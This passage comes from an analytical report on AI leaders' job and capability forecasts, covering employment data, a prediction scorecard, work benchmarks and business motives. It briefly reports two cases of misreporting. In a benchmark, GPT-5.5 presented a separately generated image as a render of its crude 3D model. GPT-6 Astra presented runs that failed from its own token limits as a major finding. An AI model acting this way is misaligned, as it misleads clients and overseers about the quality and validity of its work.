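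Kharazian and colleagues tried to address this by comparing heavy adopters only with firms that became heavy adopters later, which removes much of the problem but not all of it. In 3 of the 11 months they checked before adoption, the two groups' staff numbers already differed by more than chance would easily explain. By 18 months after adoption, the difference had reached about 32%, which seems like a large effect to attribute to spending $34 a month per employee.

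Heavy adopters also employed relatively few people. Based on the study's averages, they had about 44,000 staff in total, compared with about 770,000 at light adopters. The firms where hiring boomed therefore employed roughly one in eighteen of all workers at adopters.

Even if AI did cause the growth, adopters may have grown by taking customers from firms that don't adopt it, a point Brynjolfsson made on X in reply to the study, according to Herrera. For example, one of two 100-person accountancy firms might adopt AI, win half of the other's clients and grow to 110 people, while the other shrinks to 50. A study of adopters would record 10% growth, although the two firms together had lost 40 jobs. Amodei expects start-ups to spread AI in this way, so the same result could fit his forecast as well as Huang's.

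The staff records also end in February 2026. Huang says AI became productive only around November 2025, so nearly all of this growth happened before the AI he is talking about.

### Layoffs and unemployment

Companies have blamed AI for a growing number of layoffs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. AI's share is much higher among the large cuts that companies announce publicly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 87,714 of these to AI in the first five months of 2026, or 22% of its total, according to Ellison's *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%. The Rest Saw Nothing* (2026).

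Both counts depend on what companies say. Huang suspects that some executives blame AI because it sounds more modern than admitting they hired too many people during the pandemic. Others may not mention it for fear of public anger. Neither count includes the junior jobs that firms never advertised, where AI seems to have had the most effect.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. That supports Huang's claim that building AI creates hundreds of thousands of jobs, and for now the gain is larger than the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. But the new jobs often require different skills and are in different places, so many laid-off workers can't easily take them.

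In November 2026, US unemployment was 4.0% and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. In 2025, Amodei had warned of 10–20% unemployment. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) describes three levels of disruption, and even the mildest has unemployment of about 5%.

SIEPR found that unemployment had risen slightly less since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). Among recent graduates, it had risen by 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6%. Herrera describes a Californian study that found no statewide jump in claims for unemployment benefit from exposed occupations, but did find more claims from graduates in the most exposed jobs and from workers in such jobs around San Francisco.

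The investment boom may be hiding some of AI's damage to employment. Furman estimates that the boom and the stock market have together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Without them, the November rate might have been 4.3%, still far below Amodei's figure. If the boom ended just as firms began to automate on a large scale, the two effects on unemployment would be hard to tell apart.

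### Are the job losses late, or not coming?

Unemployment of 4% has at least three possible explanations. AI may still be unable to do enough of most jobs, firms may be slow to use what it can do, or firms may already be using it and finding enough new demand to keep workers busy. Large job losses could still come under the first two explanations, and only the third supports Huang's view.

Prices and sales could help show whether disruption has been limited because demand has absorbed a large rise in productivity or because firms have been slow to make use of AI. If demand were absorbing the rise, exposed services such as bookkeeping or translation would have become much cheaper and customers would be buying far more of them. If firms were slow, neither prices nor sales would have changed much. The weak productivity figures and the shallow use that executives report suggest that slowness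 explains most of the lack of disruption so far. That favours Altman's current account of the past three years, but it also means that Huang's prediction is still largely untested.

Executives don't expect a sudden change. Those surveyed by Baslandze and her colleagues expected AI to reduce employment slightly on balance in the near term, with large companies planning to cut more routine clerical posts. According to 凤凰网, the share of chief executives who expected their AI investments to cause major layoffs fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Executives know their own plans, but they may be no better than anyone else at predicting what next year's models will be able to do or how competitors will use them.

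Even clear evidence for Huang's view would not rule out a later reversal. If bookkeeping became ten times cheaper and the number of bookkeepers doubled, that would prove that demand for bookkeeping is elastic, but employment in the worked example also rises steeply before it collapses. Better evidence would come from an occupation in which AI already does nearly everything without supervision. If people still kept their jobs there because customers wanted them or the law required them, Amodei's argument would be seriously weakened.

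A jump in unemployment would not prove Amodei right about lasting losses, because temporary and lasting losses would look the same at first. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles down, from an enduring fall in demand for people's work. An accountant who needs two years to retrain and one who will never work again are both unemployed in the first month. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only by following displaced workers for several years after firms had finished adopting AI, and by ruling out an ordinary recession as the cause. Even on Amodei's dates, that evidence would not arrive until the 2030s.

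## How earlier predictions have turned out

Several of the leaders' predictions had deadlines that have already passed, but nobody can settle the argument over lasting job losses until at least the 2030s.

To compare the predictions fairly, this section applies the same rules to every leader. It counts only predictions with a date, which excludes Hassabis's ten-times formula and Huang's remark that people will be busier. Each prediction is judged by the leader's own words, not by a headline, and if the leader gave a range of dates, the deadline is the end of the range. A prediction is right if it comes true by its deadline, wrong if it doesn't, and too vague if nobody could tell. One hedged with "may" or "might" is still wrong if it doesn't come true, since otherwise it could never fail. One whose deadline is still a month away in early December 2026 is not yet due, even if it looks hopeless.

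| Leader | Prediction | Made | Due | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Companies notice a clear change in output | Wrong |
| Altman | 2026 "will likely see" systems that "can figure out novel insights" | June 2025 | End of 2026 | AI finds an important result that experts lacked | Right |
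| Altman | 2027 "may see" robots "that can do tasks in the real world" | June 2025 | End of 2027 | General-purpose robots do ordinary paid work | Not yet due |
| Amodei | A model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027 | February 2025 | End of 2027 | One model matches top scientists in several fields | Not yet due |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | September 2025 | Share of new code | Wrong |
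| Amodei | AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2025 | March 2026 | Share of new code | Wrong |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years | May 2025 | Mid-2030 | Number of such jobs | Not yet due |
| Amodei | "Six to 12 months" until models do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work | January 2026 | January 2027 | Models finish most engineering assignments unaided | Not yet due |
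| Hassabis | Even odds of AGI by the end of the decade | February 2025 | 2030 | A system meets his own definition | Not yet due |
| Hassabis | First effects on junior jobs and internships "this year" | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Young workers lose ground in jobs exposed to AI | Right |
| Suleyman | Chatbots' made-up facts "largely eliminated by 2025" | 2023 | End of 2025 | Users can stop checking routine answers | Wrong |
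| Suleyman | Most professional tasks "fully automated" in 12 to 18 months | February 2026 | August 2027 | AI does most such tasks to a professional standard | Not yet due |
| Huang | AI passes any test people take, within five years | March 2024 | March 2029 | Exam and benchmark scores | Not yet due |
| Huang | In two years, companies still can't connect to AI and "just sit back" | September 2026 | September 2028 | AI raises output without direction from staff | Not yet due |
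| Zuckerberg | Probably in 2025, an AI that works as a mid-level engineer | January 2025 | End of 2025 | AI does the job of such an engineer | Wrong |
| Zuckerberg | The rest of the decade decides whether AI empowers people or replaces them | July 2025 | 2030 | None | Too vague |

Five of the seven predictions with a clear result were wrong. The six men have made many more predictions, so this count means little. How the five failed is more informative.

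### Mathematics on time, programming late

Altman forecast the arrival of AI agents in a January 2025 blog post. People often credit him with predicting agents in 2025, insights in 2026 and robots in 2027, but the part about agents described what had already happened. He wrote in June 2025 that the year "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". Agents did arrive, but the executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey had seen little effect on productivity, though a few software companies could reasonably object that their own output had changed a great deal.

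His prediction for 2026 came true several times. OpenAI's models produced a computer-checked proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the result in November (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). The same month, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model took three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008 (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two open problems in black hole physics that the new model solved during testing.

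People had posed all these questions, so the results don't meet Hassabis's standard for AGI. But a proof that experts had failed to find for years must contain an idea they didn't have, so the results do match what Altman said.

The robot prediction will be harder to judge. Industrial robots have done "tasks in the real world" since the 1960s, so taken literally, the prediction was already true when he made it. He must have meant more versatile robots, and the table's test is based on a guess about what he had in mind.

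Amodei made his forecasts about code at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, without specifying whose code. Even his own company seems to have missed both deadlines, which fell in September 2025 and March 2026. By May 2026, Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of its new code, and it would presumably have said so if the figure had been above 90%. Still, the forecast had sounded absurd to many programmers, and it was late by perhaps a year at the companies that use AI most.

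Zuckerberg predicted on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI would be able to do the work of a mid-level engineer in 2025, which was too early as well. In January 2026, Amodei, whose company had better coding models than Meta, was still forecasting that models would do most of an engineer's work. Meta's plan to replace thousands of staff with agents also proved unrealistic that year. A generous listener might point out that Zuckerberg said "sort of" a mid-level engineer, and that AI could certainly write good code by the end of 2025.

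In March 2024, Huang told an audience at Stanford that within five years AI would do well on every test one could imagine, and he will probably be right well before then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Such scores have been less informative about jobs than most people expected.

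Hassabis's prediction about junior jobs was right but easy to make. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found among young workers was wider in June 2026 than in July 2025, but it had opened well before Hassabis spoke, and AI may not be the main cause.

Amodei has repeatedly given a forecast of "one to five years" for entry-level jobs. At Davos he fixed its starting point, saying, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that." The forecast therefore runs out around the middle of 2030.

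### Can AI do the work yet?

The most important predictions still unresolved are Amodei's about software engineers and Suleyman's about professional tasks. Ordinary benchmarks can't test these very well, but three newer measures do better because they compare AI's output with what an employer or client would accept.

The broadest test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name in October 2025. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, 凤凰网 reported. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is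 the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

At first, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, a score of 2.5%. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) took this to suggest that AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried". The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best score had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Anthropic's other leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

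Only part of this rise came from better models. By July the testers had also given each agent a second AI to criticise its drafts, up to 24 hours per project, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. But an employer can do the same, so the higher scores are a fair measure of what AI can now do.

By a rough calculation, the rise in success rates could make AI cheaper than a freelancer. The average project paid $600, and the testers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. A client who spent the full $150 on every attempt would pay about $950 per acceptable result at a success rate of 15.8%, but about $360 at 41.3%. AI and a freelancer would cost the same at 25%, which the best score passed at some point between July and November.

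This leaves out the cost of finding the acceptable results among the bad ones. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do that, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture from the model. It delivered a crude model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. Anyone who opened the model could see that the picture hadn't come from it, but an AI judge that is bad at using the software may never open it. So for now the client has to pay someone who knows the trade to check the work.

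Long projects turned out to be no safer from automation than short ones. AI's success rate was about the same or slightly higher on work that took people longer. AI could produce digital artwork in minutes that would take a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

FrontierCode 2.0 is a better test of Amodei's forecast. Cognition, which sells AI programming tools, launched it in October 2026 to measure whether AI-written changes to real open-source software are good enough for the project to accept. That is a stricter test than whether the code runs, since working code can still be badly organised or hard to maintain. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

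More computing power won't necessarily close the gap. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at its highest setting but scored lower than at the next-highest one. At a cheaper setting, a task cost $6.72, which an engineer earns in a few minutes, so it makes sense for a company to let AI try first.

Amodei's deadline is late January 2027. Doing "most, maybe all" of what engineers do "end to end" is a higher standard than writing an acceptable change, because engineers also decide what needs changing. The best model scores just under half on the easier standard, and at Google people were still involved in most code changes in October. His prediction looks likely to fall short, though probably not by much. Some people who use the models would already say he was right. The newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read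 and write) trying GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks, and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

The third measure comes from Epoch AI, which tried to automate its own staff's work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Every result would still have needed revision or been discarded.

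OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and Latent Space reports that "Jakub", presumably Pachocki, considers GPT-6 Astra to be the intern he wanted. But when Astra ran an experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Interns do make this kind of mistake, but a good one would wonder why so many runs had failed.

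In November, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements, but again no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

An AI system can meet 82% of the requirements across a set of tasks and still complete none of them, because a task usually needs all of its requirements met. Suppose a task has ten requirements and AI has the same independent chance of meeting each. At 65%, it would complete the task about 1% of the time, at 82% about 14%, at 95% about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. Steady improvement would therefore look like continual failure for years, and then many tasks would become automatable in quick succession. But if the last few percent are the hardest to gain, the period of failure could last much longer.

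Epoch's test also gets harder as AI improves. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, AI will always appear to be some way from mastering the work.

Suleyman's prediction therefore has a small chance of coming true, but only if "fully automated" doesn't require firms to have adopted the technology. AI could meet that weaker standard in freelance design by August 2027, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen by 25 points since July. But the index hardly covers the office professions he named.

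### One success or every time

Altman, who admits that he misjudged entry-level jobs, thinks the industry predicted the technology better than society's response to it. The table only partly supports this view. One of the five technical predictions with a result was right, as was one of the two about companies and jobs, a very modest prediction by Hassabis.

The results fit better with a distinction based on what each prediction needed to come true. Altman's prediction about insights needed one system to succeed once, and the developers could choose the problem and check the answer. Suleyman's prediction about made-up facts needed AI to be reliable nearly every time, for everybody. Amodei's predictions about code share needed millions of programmers to change how they worked. Suleyman's and Amodei's look like technical predictions, but they depend on reliability or adoption, which both come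 later than the first impressive result.

Most predictions about jobs will come true only if AI systems are both reliable and adopted. An AI system can make history by proving a famous conjecture after 99 failed attempts, but if it needs as many attempts to prepare a client's tax return, it is useless unless somebody can tell which return is correct. The leaders' record so far is a reason to believe their predictions that AI will do something remarkable, and to add a year or more to their dates for when it will do something routinely.

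The score is also unfair to Amodei. He made five of the sixteen predictions and two of the five that failed, largely because he gives dates and numbers. Huang and Zuckerberg rarely attach a deadline to their claim that AI will create more work, so there is usually no date by which it can be judged to have failed.

### How outsiders' forecasts compare

People outside the companies expect the largest changes much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. Both answers assumed that it would happen this century, so including people who think it won't would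 make the dates later.

Amodei expects powerful AI about twenty years sooner, but part of that gap comes from different definitions. His covers most fields, whereas the panel's milestone requires AI to overtake professionals in every occupation, so a single exception would delay it. If AI overtook professionals in 90% of occupations by 2028 but not in the last one until 2050, he and the panel could both be right.

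Hassabis's gap with the panel reflects a real disagreement about the technology rather than a lower bar for AGI. His bar is so high that a system that met it would presumably also pass the panel's test, yet in October he expected AGI by late 2029 at the latest, nearly two decades before either median.

The panel answered before most of the year's surprises. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index at the time was 4.17%, about a tenth of the November figure. Hassabis became more impatient over those months, and the panel might have too.

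Superforecasters have also been badly wrong about AI, but unlike the leaders, they underestimated its progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved this in July 2025. If company leaders tend to predict dates that are too early and outside forecasters dates that are too late, the most likely date is somewhere between 2029 and 2047, which is a wide range.

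In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic compared its employees' expectations of AI with the public's. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, versus 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how quickly it would improve.

This standard is much easier to meet than the panel's. One discovery in one field would meet it, and some physicists might argue that the Yang–Mills proof already comes close. An Anthropic employee could expect the discovery by 2030 and still agree with the panel that AI won't outdo professionals in every occupation until 2050. The 91% figure also doesn't show agreement with Amodei's date, since he predicted Nobel-level ability across many fields for three years earlier.

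## Whether business interest and audience explain the differences

Unlike most outside forecasters, the six leaders run companies that sell AI products or chips. Critics therefore often attribute their predictions to their companies' needs or to the audience they were addressing. Both suspicions are reasonable, but a company's interest can explain a forecast only if a different forecast would have been worse for the company.

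### What each company could gain

| Company | What it sells, and to whom | How an alarming forecast could help | How a reassuring forecast could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips, to nearly every AI company | If AI can replace staff, employers will pay for far more computing | Fewer people resist AI or ask governments to slow it |
| Anthropic | AI models, mainly to businesses | Its models look powerful and its caution looks valuable | Firms can buy Claude without frightening their staff |
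| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions to the public, and a stake in its future to investors | Investors fund a company that may transform the economy | People subscribe to a helpful tool more readily than to a threat |
| Meta | Advertising, and devices such as smart glasses | Rivals' office AI looks like a danger that personal AI can counter | People let Meta's AI into their daily lives |
| Microsoft | Office software and cloud computing, to employers | Employers buy AI to do office work | Employers keep their office workers and the software those workers use |
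| Google | Search advertising and cloud computing | Businesses rush to rent computing and AI models | Consumers keep spending, and regulators keep away |

Each of these companies could gain from either an alarming or a reassuring forecast. Stout (2026), who founded a rival AI company, webAI, argued in Fortune that fear helps AI companies justify the billions they have raised without a matching return. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* argues almost the opposite, that big investors want predictable growth and stable rules, and that a company expected to cause mass unemployment could attract antitrust scrutiny just as it tries to go public. If both alarm and reassurance help a company raise money, its need for money doesn't explain why its chief executive chose one over the other.

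Suppose a chief executive who cares only about sales would warn of major disruption 60% of the time, and one who says what he believes would do so 50% of the time. After hearing a warning, a listener who had thought the two equally likely should raise the chance that the executive cares only about sales from 50% to only about 55%.

Microsoft has business reasons both to play down AI's disruption and to play it up. It sells much of its office software by the user, so a customer that replaces half its accountants with AI needs fewer licences. Investors have noticed the danger to such businesses. Software companies lost $285 billion in market value soon after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI tool for office work, according to *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a Bloomberg interview with Amodei. If Suleyman had wanted only to protect Microsoft's licences, he would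 have talked like Huang instead of predicting that AI would soon automate most professional tasks. But Microsoft also sells AI and cloud computing, so business interest could explain his forecast too.

Business interest also seems a poor explanation for Hassabis's prediction, which makes the largest claim about the size of the change. TBPN Digest's *Breaking down the AI leadership landscape* (2025) summarises a discussion that rated AI leaders by how strongly they believe in AGI and how badly their companies need it. OpenAI and Anthropic rated high on both. Google's leadership rated high on belief, although the company's search and advertising businesses would do fine without AGI.

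The companies' interests also overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and have invested in it, and their cloud services generated about 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a digest of news reports. Huang's company, Nvidia, supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it will probably sell more chips if Amodei's warnings persuade a bank that Claude is powerful enough to buy.

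Business interest better explains who wants a slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September, Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed within hours and Huang objected, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A shared slowdown would help the leading labs keep their lead and be unwelcome to a company that sells chips or, like Meta, is trying to catch up. Business interest explains Musk's and Nadella's support less well, because neither xAI nor Microsoft makes one of the leading models.

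### The "doom marketing" dispute

Huang and Amodei have argued over motives since at least 2025, when Huang suggested that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. His company told Fortune (2025) that he had never said this and had called for a national transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic.

In April 2026, Huang called talk of mass job losses "counter-productive, and in fact hurtful" (The National, 2026). He said that some people develop a "God complex" when they become chief executives. He didn't name Amodei, but he paraphrased Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. He also complained that such warnings could leave the country short of workers it badly needs (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*).

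Whether a warning does that kind of harm depends on whether it is true. A student who gives up accountancy because of a false alarm loses a career, but one who never hears a justified warning may spend years training for a job that is about to disappear. Huang's complaint therefore doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. He also argues against the forecast by distinguishing a job's tasks from its purpose, but that argument has to be judged separately.

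In July he also accused some companies of self-interest, telling Axios that they hoped for "regulations to their advantage". The usual suspicion is that big companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that start-ups can't. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic had favoured policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. His November proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh. This largely answers the complaint about start-ups, but a company the size of Meta would come under the rules just as it caught up.

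Huang is open to the same suspicion. He said on the podcast No Priors that a "doomer narrative" was unhelpful to society. midian182 pointed out in *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* that this opinion was not very surprising from the man whose hardware runs the AI industry.

It isn't clear that warning of catastrophe is good for business. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and critics say it stresses catastrophe while offering itself as the solution (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). But Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, treated Amodei's constant talk of a safety problem as a marketing mistake. Fortune reported that when Anthropic filed to list its shares in October, it named its feud with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation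 among the risks to its business. Warnings may both attract cautious customers and annoy the government, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

Amodei's first defence is that people judge him from three-second clips on social media, though he discusses remedies in every interview. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg this in June. "No doom is coming," he said, but he wanted society to see the danger in advance. He has a point about the clips, since Fortune has repeatedly written that he predicted the loss of half of *all* white-collar jobs.

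In August, in a long post on X that Willison (2026) excerpted, Amodei went further and argued that people are right to worry. He denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause of their gloom about AI. He blamed a "crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which ordinary people always suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. He thought advertisements promising that AI would cure cancer would only deepen this suspicion, and that "actually curing cancer" would work better. He concluded that it does no good to distract people from risks they "instinctively understand are real" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

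If people distrust every new technology that companies offer them, their distrust of AI is poor evidence that it is dangerous, because they would distrust it even if it were safe. Amodei may be right about both the source of the fear and the risk, but he needs separate evidence for the risk.

Some of that evidence comes from people who don't run AI companies. Almost 200 economists backed July's public warning about AI's effect on the economy (Nusca, 2026, *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement*). Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will do much for productivity, thought AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within the next decade (Guggenheim, 2026, *AI’s Economic Reckoning*).

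That is about 1% of jobs a year. Amodei's forecast for entry-level office work comes to about 5% of all jobs over at most five years, on the rough assumptions used earlier, which is also at least 1% a year. The prediction that Huang's side treats as doom marketing is therefore not far from the estimate of a sceptic with no AI model to sell. (Amodei's larger claim, that AI will eventually do everything, goes far beyond it.)

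### Why the tone softened in the summer

Both Amodei and Altman sounded calmer about AI's effect on jobs in May 2026 than before. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that both their companies were reportedly preparing to list their shares at the time, at valuations of about $1 trillion each. Many people concluded that the planned listings explained the change in tone.

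David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, gave the Wall Street Journal two explanations, which 凤凰网 relayed in July. The leaders may have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing nearly as fast as they had expected, or they may have realised that it is "simply bad business to say that your great new product will destroy the economy", as Tech Brew quotes him.

The first explanation has good support. Rogelberg reports that the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change since ChatGPT came out in the mix of occupations or in how long people in jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. The companies that buy AI had also changed their minds months earlier. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon of chief executives, most of whom had no AI company to take public, the share who expected AI to bring large job cuts fell from 46% to 20%. It was already down to 24% by December 2025, so about 85%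 of the fall came before Altman and Amodei changed their tone.

Altman also gave a personal reason. He had tried letting AI answer his email and Slack messages, but went back to writing replies himself because he found that people care about dealing with other people. One person's experience is weak evidence about the labour market, but it seems unlikely that he invented the story for investors, since it describes a customer giving up on the product. He also said his old fear might still come true. He had offered similar reassurance in June 2025, when he said on his brother's podcast that many jobs would go away but that people had always found new things to do.

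There is also evidence that predicting disruption is bad for business. According to 凤凰网, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that 77% of technology founders wanted the US to speed up AI innovation as much as possible, compared with about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats. An industry that wants faster AI development than much of the public does has good reason to stop predicting unemployment. Meanwhile, layoffs continued, with Tech Brew reporting almost 5,000 job cuts at Microsoft in addition to earlier ones at Meta and Amazon.

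Amazon is a useful comparison because it has been listed since 1997, so a coming share offering can't explain changes in what it says about AI. In 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AI would shrink its workforce over the next few years. In February 2026 he talked about AI's potential to create jobs, and Amazon denied that its latest 16,000 job cuts had anything to do with AI. Public hostility or the slow labour market could explain the change.

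Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at a conference on AI ethics at the Vatican in the same week that Altman was reassuring the bankers in Sydney. Olah said there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour "at very large scale", as quoted by Axios. Business interest does not easily explain his warning, because Anthropic was preparing its own share offering and would have gained as much as OpenAI from avoiding alarm.

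A sharp rise in unemployment would distinguish between Autor's two explanations for why leaders softened their forecasts. Those who were responding to evidence should become more pessimistic again, while those who were protecting their business would have even more reason to keep sounding optimistic.

### One speaker, several audiences

If audience explains the forecasts, a leader should say different things to different audiences, and Amodei seems to have done so within about a month. Speaking to bankers in May, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them ten times as productive. Bankers are potential customers, and customers worried about staff morale would like to hear something like this. In his June policy essay, addressed mainly to governments, he warned of lasting job loss and proposed taxes and income support.

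But both statements come from a theory he had already published in January. The 90% remark describes the second stage of his story about farming, in which the work left to people grows, and the warning describes the third, in which machines do nearly everything. He told each audience about the stage that concerned it most. Anyone who heard only his speech to the bankers would have badly misjudged his view, because it left out part of his forecast.

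The June essay left out his figures on entry-level jobs and unemployment, but he repeated them in interviews the same month. He told Bloomberg that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and made the point about 90% of a job in the same interview. On ABC News he again predicted unemployment of 10–20%, this time with economic growth of 5–10% a year. (His 2024 essay had suggested 10–20% growth.) He would probably not have repeated his most frightening figures on television if the omission had been a retreat meant to calm the public before a share offering.

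Suleyman told readers of the Financial Times, many of whom buy office software, that AI would fully automate most professional tasks, and told listeners to a technology podcast that tasks aren't jobs. He had drawn that distinction before either interview, so he too mostly changed his emphasis. Zuckerberg is harder to defend, because his public advice to companies conflicted with the plan Reuters described for Meta's own staff.

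Hassabis has repeated the same forecast to newspaper readers, investors, students and policymakers, so audience can't explain it. However, it is a slogan with no unit or starting date, which makes it easy to repeat to anyone because it commits him to nothing that a particular audience would dislike. He does vary what he adds. He told Stanford students that AI would make them "super powered", and gave policymakers a plan for safety tests.

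His predicted date for AGI also moved, but it kept moving closer as AI improved, as one would expect from someone following the evidence. It continued to move closer after he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August. That is only a weak test of whether business interest shapes his predictions, since he remains Alphabet's chief scientist.

### A call to slow down, eleven days after listing

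Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reports that Amodei promised that day not to let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development. He described a pace that was cautious but still faster than before, telling CNBC that the company was like a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and was choosing to go at 90 while working out how to do it safely.

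Eleven days later Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed a speed limit. Anthropic had just raised $119.5 billion, and a cynic could say that he had waited for the money before speaking frankly, or that he thought a responsible image would please his new shareholders. The first explanation is hard to square with his call for a slowdown in September, which came two months before he needed anyone to buy the shares and meant that investors knew his views when they bought.

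The steps Amodei announced also put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. It delayed its next model by six weeks, and the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half the lead of a lab that is three months ahead. According to Parekh, Anthropic also began moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior, from improving its models' abilities to security and alignment, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. But Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to investor pressure on AI labs. Amodei seems willing to give up some commercial advantage for his beliefs, though much less than he wants the law to require of everyone.

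Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% to $106.45 on the day the essay appeared, their highest close since the listing. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) suggested that investors welcomed the emphasis on safety. If they did, slowing down was good for business, and the essay would not be evidence of sincerity.

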